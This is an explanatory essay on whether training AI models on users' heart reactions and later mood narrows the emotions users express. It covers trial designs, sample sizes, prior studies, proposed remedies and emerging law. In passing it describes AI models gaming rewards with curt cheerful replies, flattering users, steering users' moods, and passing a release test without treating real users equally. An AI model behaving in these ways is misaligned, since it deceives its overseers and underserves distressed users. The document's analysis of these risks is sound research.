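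Labels show what readers think a message expresses, but only the writer can say what they felt. Researchers could ask a sample of users about their emotions shortly after they write to an assistant. These self-reports can also be wrong, since people may misremember or hide their feelings, and being asked about sadness might prompt someone to mention it. But comparing self-reports with labels would help show whether users feel less sadness or only express less of it. If users report sadness as often as before while annotators find less of it in their messages, users are probably holding it back. If both decline, users may simply be less sad.

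## Study designs that could attribute a change to training

Suppose that a company starts training its assistant on heart reactions, and a year later the share of users' messages expressing sadness has fallen from 10.0% to 9.8%. The training may be the cause, but there are at least five other explanations:

- Different people now use the assistant.
- The same people ask about different topics, with more spreadsheets and fewer break-ups.
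- People take their sadness somewhere else, perhaps to a friend or another chatbot.
- Public events have changed the general mood.
- The company has changed its classifier, or the old one has become less accurate.

A change of users can produce a composition effect, in which the average moves although no individual has changed. Imagine 1,000 users who all write the same number of messages. Sadness appears in 8% of the messages from 900 of them, and in 28% of the messages from the other 100, who are distressed. Then ten distressed users leave and everyone else carries on as before:

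before: (900 × 8% + 100 × 28%) / 1,000 = 10.0%

after: (900 × 8% + 90 × 28%) / 990 = 9.8%

The departure of 1% of the users explains the entire fall.

Differences in who keeps using a chatbot can also hide narrowing. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 users in the WildChat logs. Those who varied their wording more in their first few conversations kept using the chatbot longer. Long-term users could therefore look more varied than newcomers even if each had become more repetitive.

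A sixth possible explanation, based on the WildChat logs, is familiarity. Regular users kept bringing new tasks, but within about five conversations each had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request. Each user's phrasing became less varied, but users still differed from one another. Zhu and colleagues did not measure emotion, but emotional expression might settle in the same way with any assistant, however its developers had trained it.

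### A randomised trial lasting months

Random assignment deals with most of these explanations at once, because familiarity, public events and new topics should affect every group about equally. The strongest design would have six steps:

1. Train versions of one assistant that differ only in the weight on affect signals, which sets how much those signals count in the reward. Meta's weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 would be a reasonable choice.
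2. Assign users to the versions at random and keep them there for several months.
3. Keep one more group on a fixed model that receives no updates. The other versions may keep changing as the company retrains them, and this group shows how expression changes when the assistant does not.
4. Follow the same people throughout, including those who stop using the assistant, and analyse everyone in the group they started in.
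5. Collect writing and self-reports away from the assistant. Participants could write a paragraph about their week without AI help and report which emotions they had felt.
6. Switch everyone to the same model and keep measuring for a few more months.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing study. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of Llama 3.1 that ranged from cold and formal to eager for a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers created the versions by adjusting the model's internal activity rather than by training it on users' reactions. They measured attachment, mood and opinions of the assistant, but did not measure the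 range of emotions people expressed.

In their study, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Researchers running a week-long trial could therefore mistake a reaction to novelty for a lasting one. Participants also found moderately relationship-seeking versions more appealing than the most extreme one, so researchers who compared only a weight of 0 with a very high weight could miss an effect that peaks in between.

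A group without an assistant would show whether using one at all changes expression. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave its control group word games such as Wordle instead of a chatbot, and surveyed participants again four weeks after the study ended.

Dropout is a serious problem for a long trial because it can bring back the composition effect. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI answered a second survey about a year after the first, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. If a version trained on hearts drove away 1% more of its users than the others did, and all of them were distressed, the remaining users' messages could show a fall of 0.2 percentage points without anyone having changed. Collecting writing outside the assistant helps because people can keep providing it after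 they leave.

Different explanations predict different results:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Range falls equally in every group | Familiarity, public events or a measurement error |
| Range falls more at higher weights, but recovers after the switch | People were adjusting to the replies they were getting |
| Range falls more at higher weights, and the difference lasts | People formed a habit |
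| Sadness falls in messages to the assistant but rises elsewhere | People chose another outlet |

Finding the same emotional range at every weight would count against the hypothesis, if the trial were large enough to rule out any difference that matters. Researchers would have to decide how large that difference is before seeing the data, because otherwise supporters could always say that the real effect was slightly too small to detect. A fall of the same size in every group would also count against the hypothesis, because it would mean that something other than the affect signals had caused the narrowing.

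### How many users the trial would need

The share of sad messages is a simpler outcome than emotional range, and it shows how large the trial would have to be. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent messages in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting share and d is the fall. For a fall from 10.0% to 9.8%, p is 0.1 and d is 0.002, so each group needs about 353,000 messages.

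Like the prompts in Meta's live test, however, messages from the same person are not independent. If each user contributes m messages, and the correlation between messages from the same user is ρ, the total has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1.02 million messages from 51,000 users. The requirement depends heavily on how large a fall the researchers want to detect and how common sadness is to begin with:

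| Fall in sad messages | Independent messages per group | Users per group, with 20 messages each |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0% to 9.8% | 353,000 | 51,000 |
| 10.0% to 9.5% | 56,500 | 8,200 |
| 10.0% to 9.0% | 14,100 | 2,000 |
| 1.00% to 0.98% | 3.9 million | 563,000 |

Collecting more messages from each person reduces the number of users needed, but even with unlimited messages, the first row would still require about 35,000 users per group because the differences between people remain. Comparing each user with their own earlier messages helps more. With 20 messages per person from before the trial, the requirement could fall from 51,000 users to about 27,000, provided that people's habits are otherwise stable.

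A large company could manage this. Meta's live test of heart training collected at least a million prompts for each version, though a trial of emotional range would also need to follow the same people for months. Academic researchers could realistically look for a fall of one percentage point. It would also be easier to argue that a fall of that size is worth worrying about.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

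OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have already combined an analysis of ordinary use with a randomised trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used automated classifiers to detect signs of emotion, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months and received 4,076 survey responses.

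Most of the heavy users rarely or never showed most of these signs, while a small minority showed them in over half of their conversations. Over time, the signs generally became less common or stayed level, although they increased for some users. A decline could mean that people were learning to hold back emotion, but the way they were selected offers a simpler explanation. People entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode. If they were also unusually emotional that day, their later conversations would look calmer even if their habits had not changed. Phang and colleagues say they could not separate the model's influence from events in users' lives.

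*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. They used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in one of nine conditions. The conditions combined three ways of talking to the model (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

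In the project's platform data, most signs of emotion were 3–10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In its trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, text users showed the most emotion. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Researchers with only the platform data could easily have attributed the difference to voice itself rather than to the people who chose it.

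The trial also provides some evidence against the idea that people quickly copy an assistant's tone. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but users did not clearly express more emotion in return. The result is less informative about training on affect signals, because the researchers created the two voices with written instructions and did not test whether either responded better to some emotions than to others. The trial was also too small to detect subtle changes. Under the assumptions used above, comparing two groups of 327 people could reliably detect a fall in sad messages only if it was about two percentage points or more, however much each person wrote.

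By the end, participants on average were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without AI, so holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. Phang and colleagues list adding such a group among the improvements they would make. Without one, a trial of affect training could still compare different weights, but it could not show how much of any narrowing came from using an assistant at all.

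### More positive by the end of a conversation

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that users sounded slightly more positive by the end of conversations involving coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice. The company compared the user's first three and last three messages in conversations with at least six user messages, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the most common result was no change.

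The shift in tone during a conversation may reflect how people ask for help. Someone might begin with "My sister isn't speaking to me and I feel awful" and end with "OK, I'll text her tomorrow". Anthropic acknowledges that people may describe a problem in negative terms and then discuss it more neutrally. The same person could follow this pattern in fifty conversations and be just as upset at the start of the last one as at the start of the first.

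To find a lasting change, researchers would have to compare how the same people begin their conversations over several months. Anthropic's data came from two weeks in April 2025 and included no more than 1.15 conversations per user on average in any category, which made that comparison impossible. The six-message minimum also excluded people who gave up early after an unwelcome reply, who may have had the most reason to hold back next time. Anthropic says it can't make claims about lasting emotional benefits, only that the absence of negative spirals is reassuring.

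### Designs open to outsiders

Outside researchers can't assign ChatGPT users to different models, but they can study what happens when a company changes a model for its own reasons. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is unusually relevant because its training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Researchers with access to chat logs could compare users' messages before, during and after the update. However, the update lasted only a few days, which is very little time to form a habit, and the reward was not the only change.

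An update can also affect users' emotions because they dislike it. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, many users were upset to lose GPT-4o. One Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) describes crying all morning. If a study had found more sadness in messages that month, it might only have detected grief over the old model. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, OpenAI then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, so which model people used after that depended partly on their own choices.

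Even a welcome update can change how people write. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their first requests to GPT-4 differed more from their last requests to GPT-3.5 than those last requests differed from one another. The researchers think these users had started experimenting again, but swapping one stock phrase for another would produce the same result. In either case, a study of an update would need to continue long after the switch.

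Outages are more sudden, and users don't choose them. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares stock trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days. The same method could test whether people's posts on a forum become more emotional when ChatGPT is unavailable. If they did, the most likely reason would be that ChatGPT had been helping to write them, since a habit formed over months is unlikely to disappear within hours. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is more promising because it lasted about four weeks, but *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that people could get around it with a VPN, making its effects look smaller. Neither an outage nor a ban can isolate affect training, because both remove the whole assistant.

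A staggered launch gives researchers a comparison group. If a company releases a new model in some countries first, they can calculate

effect = change where the model launched − change where it had not

Suppose the share of messages that are sad falls from 10.0% to 9.5% in the first countries and from 10.4% to 10.1% elsewhere. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.2 percentage points, since 0.3 points of the 0.5-point fall would apparently have happened anyway. This estimate is valid only if the two sets of countries would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and an election or a natural disaster in one of them could easily violate that assumption.

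*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study an AI writing tool that the petition site Change.org launched in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Trends in the four countries had been parallel before the launch. The tool made petitions 23% more similar to one another on the study's measure, as well as longer and more varied in vocabulary. The changes in length and vocabulary also appeared among people who had written petitions both before and after the launch, so a change in who wrote petitions cannot fully explain them. But the tool had drafted over half of the petitions written with access to it, so the study shows that published petitions changed but not whether people write differently on their own.

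*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring carry-over. The researchers examined the Reddit histories of people who used the companion chatbot Replika, from a year before each person's first post in a Replika community to a year after. They compared them with similar Reddit users, including some who had never posted about AI assistants. Replika users came to express more grief and to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. We would expect the opposite if the chatbot had taught them to sound cheerful everywhere. But people may turn to Replika because someone has died or a relationship has ended, and the researchers could match people only on what their Reddit histories revealed.

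Comparison groups can also fail because the effect spreads to them. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) estimates how often people would have used ChatGPT's favourite words if it had never been released, based on words with similar histories. The estimate is wrong if ChatGPT changed the use of those other words too. In a trial of training on emotional reactions, users in different groups might influence each other's writing, which would make the effect of the training look smaller than it is.

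### Donated chat logs

Donated logs let outside researchers follow the same people across several models. ChatGPT users can export their full history, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) describes a collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026, which covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family. Researchers could run one classifier on the whole collection.

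People who donate their chat histories differ from other users. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed the original study and donated their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users were more likely to donate if they disclosed more about themselves or had lower wellbeing. Donors may therefore express more sadness than other users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which gives enough data to study change but excludes people who tried ChatGPT and gave up.

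Researchers can estimate how likely each kind of person is to donate and adjust for it, but only using characteristics they have measured. Letting donors remove sensitive messages, as *The Rise of AI Companions* did, will also make sadness seem to decline over time if people are more reluctant to share last month's heartbreak than one from three years ago.

### Consent, privacy and differences between groups

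Companies often test models on users without telling them individually. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional wellbeing. Telling participants that a study is about sadness may change how much sadness they express, but they can consent to a study of how people use assistants and learn the precise hypothesis afterwards. In the companion-chatbot trial with the word-game group, researchers asked for chat logs only at the end, so that participants would talk to the chatbot more naturally. Participants could still refuse, but refusals would again make the donors untypical.

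To protect privacy in its platform analysis, OpenAI had software label the conversations without anyone reading them, and kept only the labels. As a result, nobody can go back to the messages to check the labels or run a better classifier. A trial could use automated labels for most participants and ask a smaller group for permission to keep their messages.

Removing names from that text may not be enough to protect participants' privacy. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) both study what donated ChatGPT histories can reveal about the people who wrote them, and the second focuses on health. Messages to friends and family are a further problem because the recipients have not consented. Giving participants a short writing task instead would avoid this problem, though people may write more guardedly to a researcher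 than to friends and family.

An average can hide opposite changes in different groups. People who speak different languages or grew up in different cultures may follow different display rules, so the same cheerful reply might discourage sadness in one group and make no difference in another. The existing studies provide little evidence on this because Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and Fang and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to non-English speakers or people outside the United States. Fang and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that older participants were more likely to be emotionally dependent on the chatbot by the end of the study, so age is worth examining too.

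Measuring effects within subgroups requires a much larger trial. To detect a fall of 0.2 points separately in Hindi speakers and English speakers, each version of the assistant would need 51,000 users of each language. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points between the effects on the two groups would take about 102,000 users of each language per version. Testing many subgroups also raises the risk of false positives. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one is 64%. Researchers should therefore choose a few important subgroups in advance and recruit enough people from each.

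A fall in sad messages from people with depression could mean that they are recovering or that they have stopped asking for help. Self-reports and writing from outside the assistant would help distinguish the two. Researchers should ask participants directly about diagnoses and let them decline to answer, instead of inferring illness from their messages. Before the trial begins, they should also set criteria for stopping it early, since a version of the assistant that discourages people from mentioning distress could harm some participants long before there is a clear difference in the average.

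## When narrower expression is a harm and what could prevent it

A fall in emotional range can be good or bad for a person, and measures such as entropy don't distinguish the two. Suppose two users each express joy, gratitude, sadness and anger equally often, which gives each an entropy of 2 bits. One stops insulting the assistant, and her anger falls from 25% to 5% of her emotional messages. The other stops mentioning his dead brother, and his sadness falls from 25% to 5%. If each user's other three emotions grow equally to make up the difference, both end up at 1.79 bits. Most people would welcome the first change but worry about the second.

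### The case for harm

When people express emotion, others can tell what they need. A friend who reads "I'm dreading the scan tomorrow" can offer to come along, but probably won't if the message gives only the time of the appointment. An assistant also has only the user's words to go on. The models that Peart and colleagues tested often did too little about distress mentioned in passing, and no model can respond to distress that a user leaves out. Developers would also lose information, because dissatisfied messages show them where an assistant went wrong.

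Some groups would probably feel more pressure to hold back than others. Ifländer and colleagues cite studies in which models, given identical scenarios, tended to attribute sadness and joy to women and more aggressive or dominant emotions to men. They call this emotional injustice, meaning that repeated misreading makes a group's emotions seem less legitimate. A woman who is furious about a bill but keeps being consoled may decide to write formally and hide her anger. In Dorn and colleagues' study, classifiers wrongly labelled text as angry more than twice as often when it was in African American English. If an assistant responds warily whenever it detects anger, speakers of that dialect would have to soften harmless remarks to be treated the same as other users. There is good evidence that models misread people, but the self-censorship that Ifländer and colleagues expect to follow is still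 a prediction.

Their most ambitious claim concerns affective self-alienation, their term for a gradual process in which a person's emotional responses come to reflect a system's influence instead of the person's own history of judging what matters. They compare it to what philosophers call adaptive preferences, where people learn to want only what is available, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A user might first leave bad days out of messages to an assistant, then stop thinking of them as worth mentioning, and eventually pay them less attention. Because emotions direct attention, the user would also be less likely to notice the loss, and the new response would feel like their own.

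Parents, friends and novels also reshape people's emotions, so proponents of the theory need a reason to single out assistants. Ifländer and colleagues point to training that rewards engagement and satisfaction over long-term wellbeing, and to a relationship in which only the user has anything at stake. These are reasons for suspicion, but they would apply equally to much advertising. The theory is also hard to test, because a contented user could be unharmed or could have changed so much that they no longer see the harm. Ifländer and colleagues accept that what people report at the time can't show which is true. Researchers would therefore need records of what the same people valued before they began using the assistant.

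In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (Springer Nature Communities), Kim recalls a job candidate whom software rejected after scoring her enthusiasm as low. She had been nervous, and in her culture restraint shows respect, but she had no way to contest the score. Kim argues for "affective sovereignty", a right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) derives the same right from the limits of measuring emotion.

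Kim turns the right into a quantity that a developer could minimise:

risk = prediction error + cost of contradicting the user + penalty for manipulation

When the system is unsure, it should ask the user what they feel instead of telling them. In Kim's simulations, adding these safeguards reduced the rate at which the system overrode users' own interpretations from 32.4% to 14.1%, and the rate at which it repeated a corrected mistake from 36.4% to 13.2%. No one has tested these safeguards with human participants.

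The simulated system also left about 70% of decisions to the user, which Kim regards as respect rather than a flaw. But silence alone can lower an override rate. If the original system always gave an interpretation, and the rate counts every decision, then staying silent at random 70% of the time would cut the rate from 32.4% to about 9.7%. Kim also defines an override in two different ways. One definition is contradicting what the user reports, while *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* defines it as naming an emotion before the user does. If an assistant says "you sound sad" and the user then agrees, only the second definition counts that as an override.

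Even a perfect override score would not rule out narrowing, because an assistant could accept everything users say about their feelings and still give sad users shorter, less warm replies.

Kim also disagrees with Ifländer and colleagues about who decides whether someone has been harmed. If people are the final interpreters of their emotions, we should usually believe a user who is happy to have become less angry. Ifländer and colleagues count an effect as harmful "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". This protects people who cannot see what they have lost, but it lets a researcher overrule a user who has thought about the change and likes it.

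### The case against treating all narrowing as harm

Some emotional expression is worth losing. Few people would miss the abuse that led Anthropic to let Claude end conversations. Someone who learns to wait ten minutes before sending a furious message to their landlord may still be angry, and may get a better result. Ordinary politeness also narrows expression. For example, guests who found a dinner dull rarely tell the host.

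Many users also want a calm assistant. In the WildChat sample studied by Jin and colleagues, far more people preferred serious, professional replies than casual, humorous ones. A person who asks for help with a tax form and never mentions sadness has not necessarily suppressed anything. Others may sensibly hold back because a company stores their messages, and encouraging them to express more emotion just to widen their emotional range would not help them.

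These points show that the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how harmful it is. They don't resolve the concerns about people whom software misreads or people who stop asking for help.

### Three questions to ask about a change

It is more useful to ask whether the person would endorse the change if they knew about it, whether they can still express the emotion when it matters, and who is worse off because of the change. The table gives likely answers for four hypothetical users.

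| Change | Would they endorse it? | Can they still express the emotion when it matters? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops insulting the assistant | Probably | Yes | Almost nobody |
| Leaves out sadness to avoid helpline numbers | Perhaps not | Yes, if they still tell friends | Mostly the user |
| Hides frustration because an employer scores their tone | No | Not at work | The employee, and colleagues who needed the warning |
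| Softens their dialect so that software doesn't detect anger | Probably not | Only in a style that isn't theirs | People whom software already misreads |

Endorsement is hard to rely on because a change in someone's emotions could also change their opinion of that change. A randomised trial could partly address this. Researchers would describe the change to participants whose assistant was not trained on affect signals and ask whether they would mind it happening to them. They would then ask the participants who had changed whether they minded it. If the unaffected group objected and the affected group did not, self-alienation could be the explanation, but it could also be that people had tried a calmer way of writing and liked it.

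The question about expression should therefore count most, because researchers can check it against behaviour. They could ask participants to describe a bad week to a friend or a set of symptoms to a doctor, without AI help, and see whether the distress comes through. A user who is brisk with an assistant but open with a doctor has lost little, but if they are brisk with the doctor too, their approval is much less reassuring.

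Narrower expression can be a harm even when a user sincerely endorses it, because the endorsement covers only that user. Ifländer and colleagues point out that friends and partners can suffer from changes in someone they know without ever having used the system.

### What developers could change

Each remedy blocks some of the routes by which training can favour certain emotions: different best replies, steering and selection.

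**Leaving affect signals out of training** blocks all three routes for those signals, provided that the company also keeps them out of its release decisions. In Meta's test, the version trained without hearts scored higher for helpfulness but received fewer hearts. A complete ban would also discard complaints, which helped models correct mistakes in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests. A developer could instead keep the criticism in a complaint and ignore the user's mood. Gaps from other sources would remain, however. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models became especially inaccurate for sad users without any training on users' reactions.

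**Counting a heart only when the reply is helpful.** One way to carry out this proposal by Han and colleagues would be

reward = predicted chance of a heart, if helpfulness is above a threshold; otherwise 0

Suppose a sad user could receive any of these replies (the scores are invented):

| Reply | Helpfulness | Chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|
| A question about what happened | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| A kind send-off with a list of resources | 1.5 | 0.15 |
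| An abrupt "Bye! Sending love!" | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Without a threshold, the abrupt goodbye gets the most hearts. A threshold of 1.4 eliminates it, but the send-off still ranks above the question. The question ranks first only if the threshold is between 1.5 and 1.6. The rule is therefore a promising defence against reward hacking, but it does little to prevent replies that politely close a subject.

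Han and colleagues have not tested the rule. The nearest evidence comes from the Llama version of LUSTER, the booking assistant. Rewarding it for task success as well as sentiment improved task completion but made simulated users less positive. A company that followed the rule might likewise have to accept somewhat less pleased users.

**Developers could be required to show a small treatment gap before release.** A matched-message test would detect a gap whether it came from heart reactions, paid raters or the original training text. The test also needs relatively few replies. If about 30% of replies contain a follow-up question and there is no gap, a developer needs roughly 1,400 replies to each version of the messages for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 percentage points.

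Choosing the limits is harder because a grieving user should get more sympathy than a cheerful one. A limit makes more sense for accuracy, refusals of harmless requests and opportunities to say more. A developer could also pass by having the model ask nobody a follow-up question, so the test needs a minimum standard as well as a maximum gap. And a model could learn to treat the test messages equally without doing the same for real ones. No company appears to have published results from using such a test as a condition of release, but this remedy measures the problem directly.

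**Not rewarding the user's later mood** removes the most direct incentive for steering, though rewarding later hearts could restore it if cheerful users give more of them. Selection between models could also restore it, as Krueger and colleagues found with learners that were supposed to ignore the future. The drawback is greatest for assistants meant to support people in distress, since RLVER's large improvement on its emotional support benchmark came from rewarding the user's later mood. Bo and colleagues' additional reward for progress in thinking about a problem is a possible compromise. Penalties for induced shifts are another, though they can reduce engagement, as they did for the far-sighted system in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

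**Letting users choose the tone.** Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that style and tone are suitable for personalisation, that emotionally charged conversations need safeguards, and that factual accuracy should be the same for everyone. If users choose different tones, a single model is less likely to push a whole population towards one way of expressing emotion. A user could ask for brief, unsentimental replies and still get a correct answer when upset.

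Gârbacea's evidence for personalisation is a gain of 15–30% on a benchmark of personalised tasks, which is weak evidence about emotional range. Gârbacea also warns that a system could lock in people's present preferences by satisfying them too well, or gradually shape the preferences it is meant to serve. An explicit setting is safer than a profile inferred from past messages. Someone who selects "cheerful" can change it next week, whereas a system that infers a preference for cheerfulness from a few good days may keep using that tone after the user is bereaved. Gârbacea recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. Many people never change their settings, though, so the default tone would still matter a great deal.

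### What current law covers

Laws in the European Union, California and China address the detection of emotion, self-harm and emotional dependence. None of the rules described here limits a treatment gap or requires a company to measure one.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(f), as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use such data, relying on the Act's definition of emotion recognition. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferring emotion from written text among the practices outside the ban. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could read the article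 more broadly.

The Commission reads the ban as stopping employers from using software to infer frustration from an employee's voice, but not from the words of an email. According to Freshfields, typing rhythm counts as biometric data, so employers also may not infer frustration from how an employee types. A call centre can analyse its customers' voices for emotion, but not its employees'. The ban does not cover someone chatting to an assistant at home, or training an assistant on heart emoji reactions.

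Where emotion recognition is legal, the organisation using it must tell people by the time they first encounter it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the examples of a wearable that infers mood and a game that captures players' expressions. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not cover a classifier that reads only the words of a chat, because it uses the same biometric definition. Further obligations for high-risk emotion recognition start on 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the amendments that postponed them, which left the existing ban in place. The Act separately prohibits manipulative techniques, but only where they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A slow decline in how often people mention sadness would be hard to fit within that prohibition.

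California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers text as well as voice. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it might include a general assistant that people use for company. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service or business operations. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) describes duties to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, maintain a safety protocol for suicide and self-harm, and report annually, and notes that users can bring civil claims. Users would not learn from the AI disclosure that the chatbot responds better to cheerful messages, and the law as signed does not restrict training on users' reactions.

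China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to addressing the problem. They cover services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, including by text. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that work assistants, customer service and similar tools are exempt if they don't offer such interaction. Providers may not cater excessively to users in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships, or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. They also may not design a service to control users' psychology.

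The rules also require providers to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise. A message about someone's depression would probably qualify as health information, but a heart reaction to a recipe probably would not, so a company could still train on many signals of emotion without separate consent.

One provision could even widen a treatment gap. When a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. This could save lives, but a cautious company might apply it to ordinary anger or grief too, much as ChatGPT's rerouting extended beyond acute distress. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), even when a violation has endangered life or health and caused harm. For serious violations, the authorities can also order a provider to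 stop offering the service, which would worry a large company far more.
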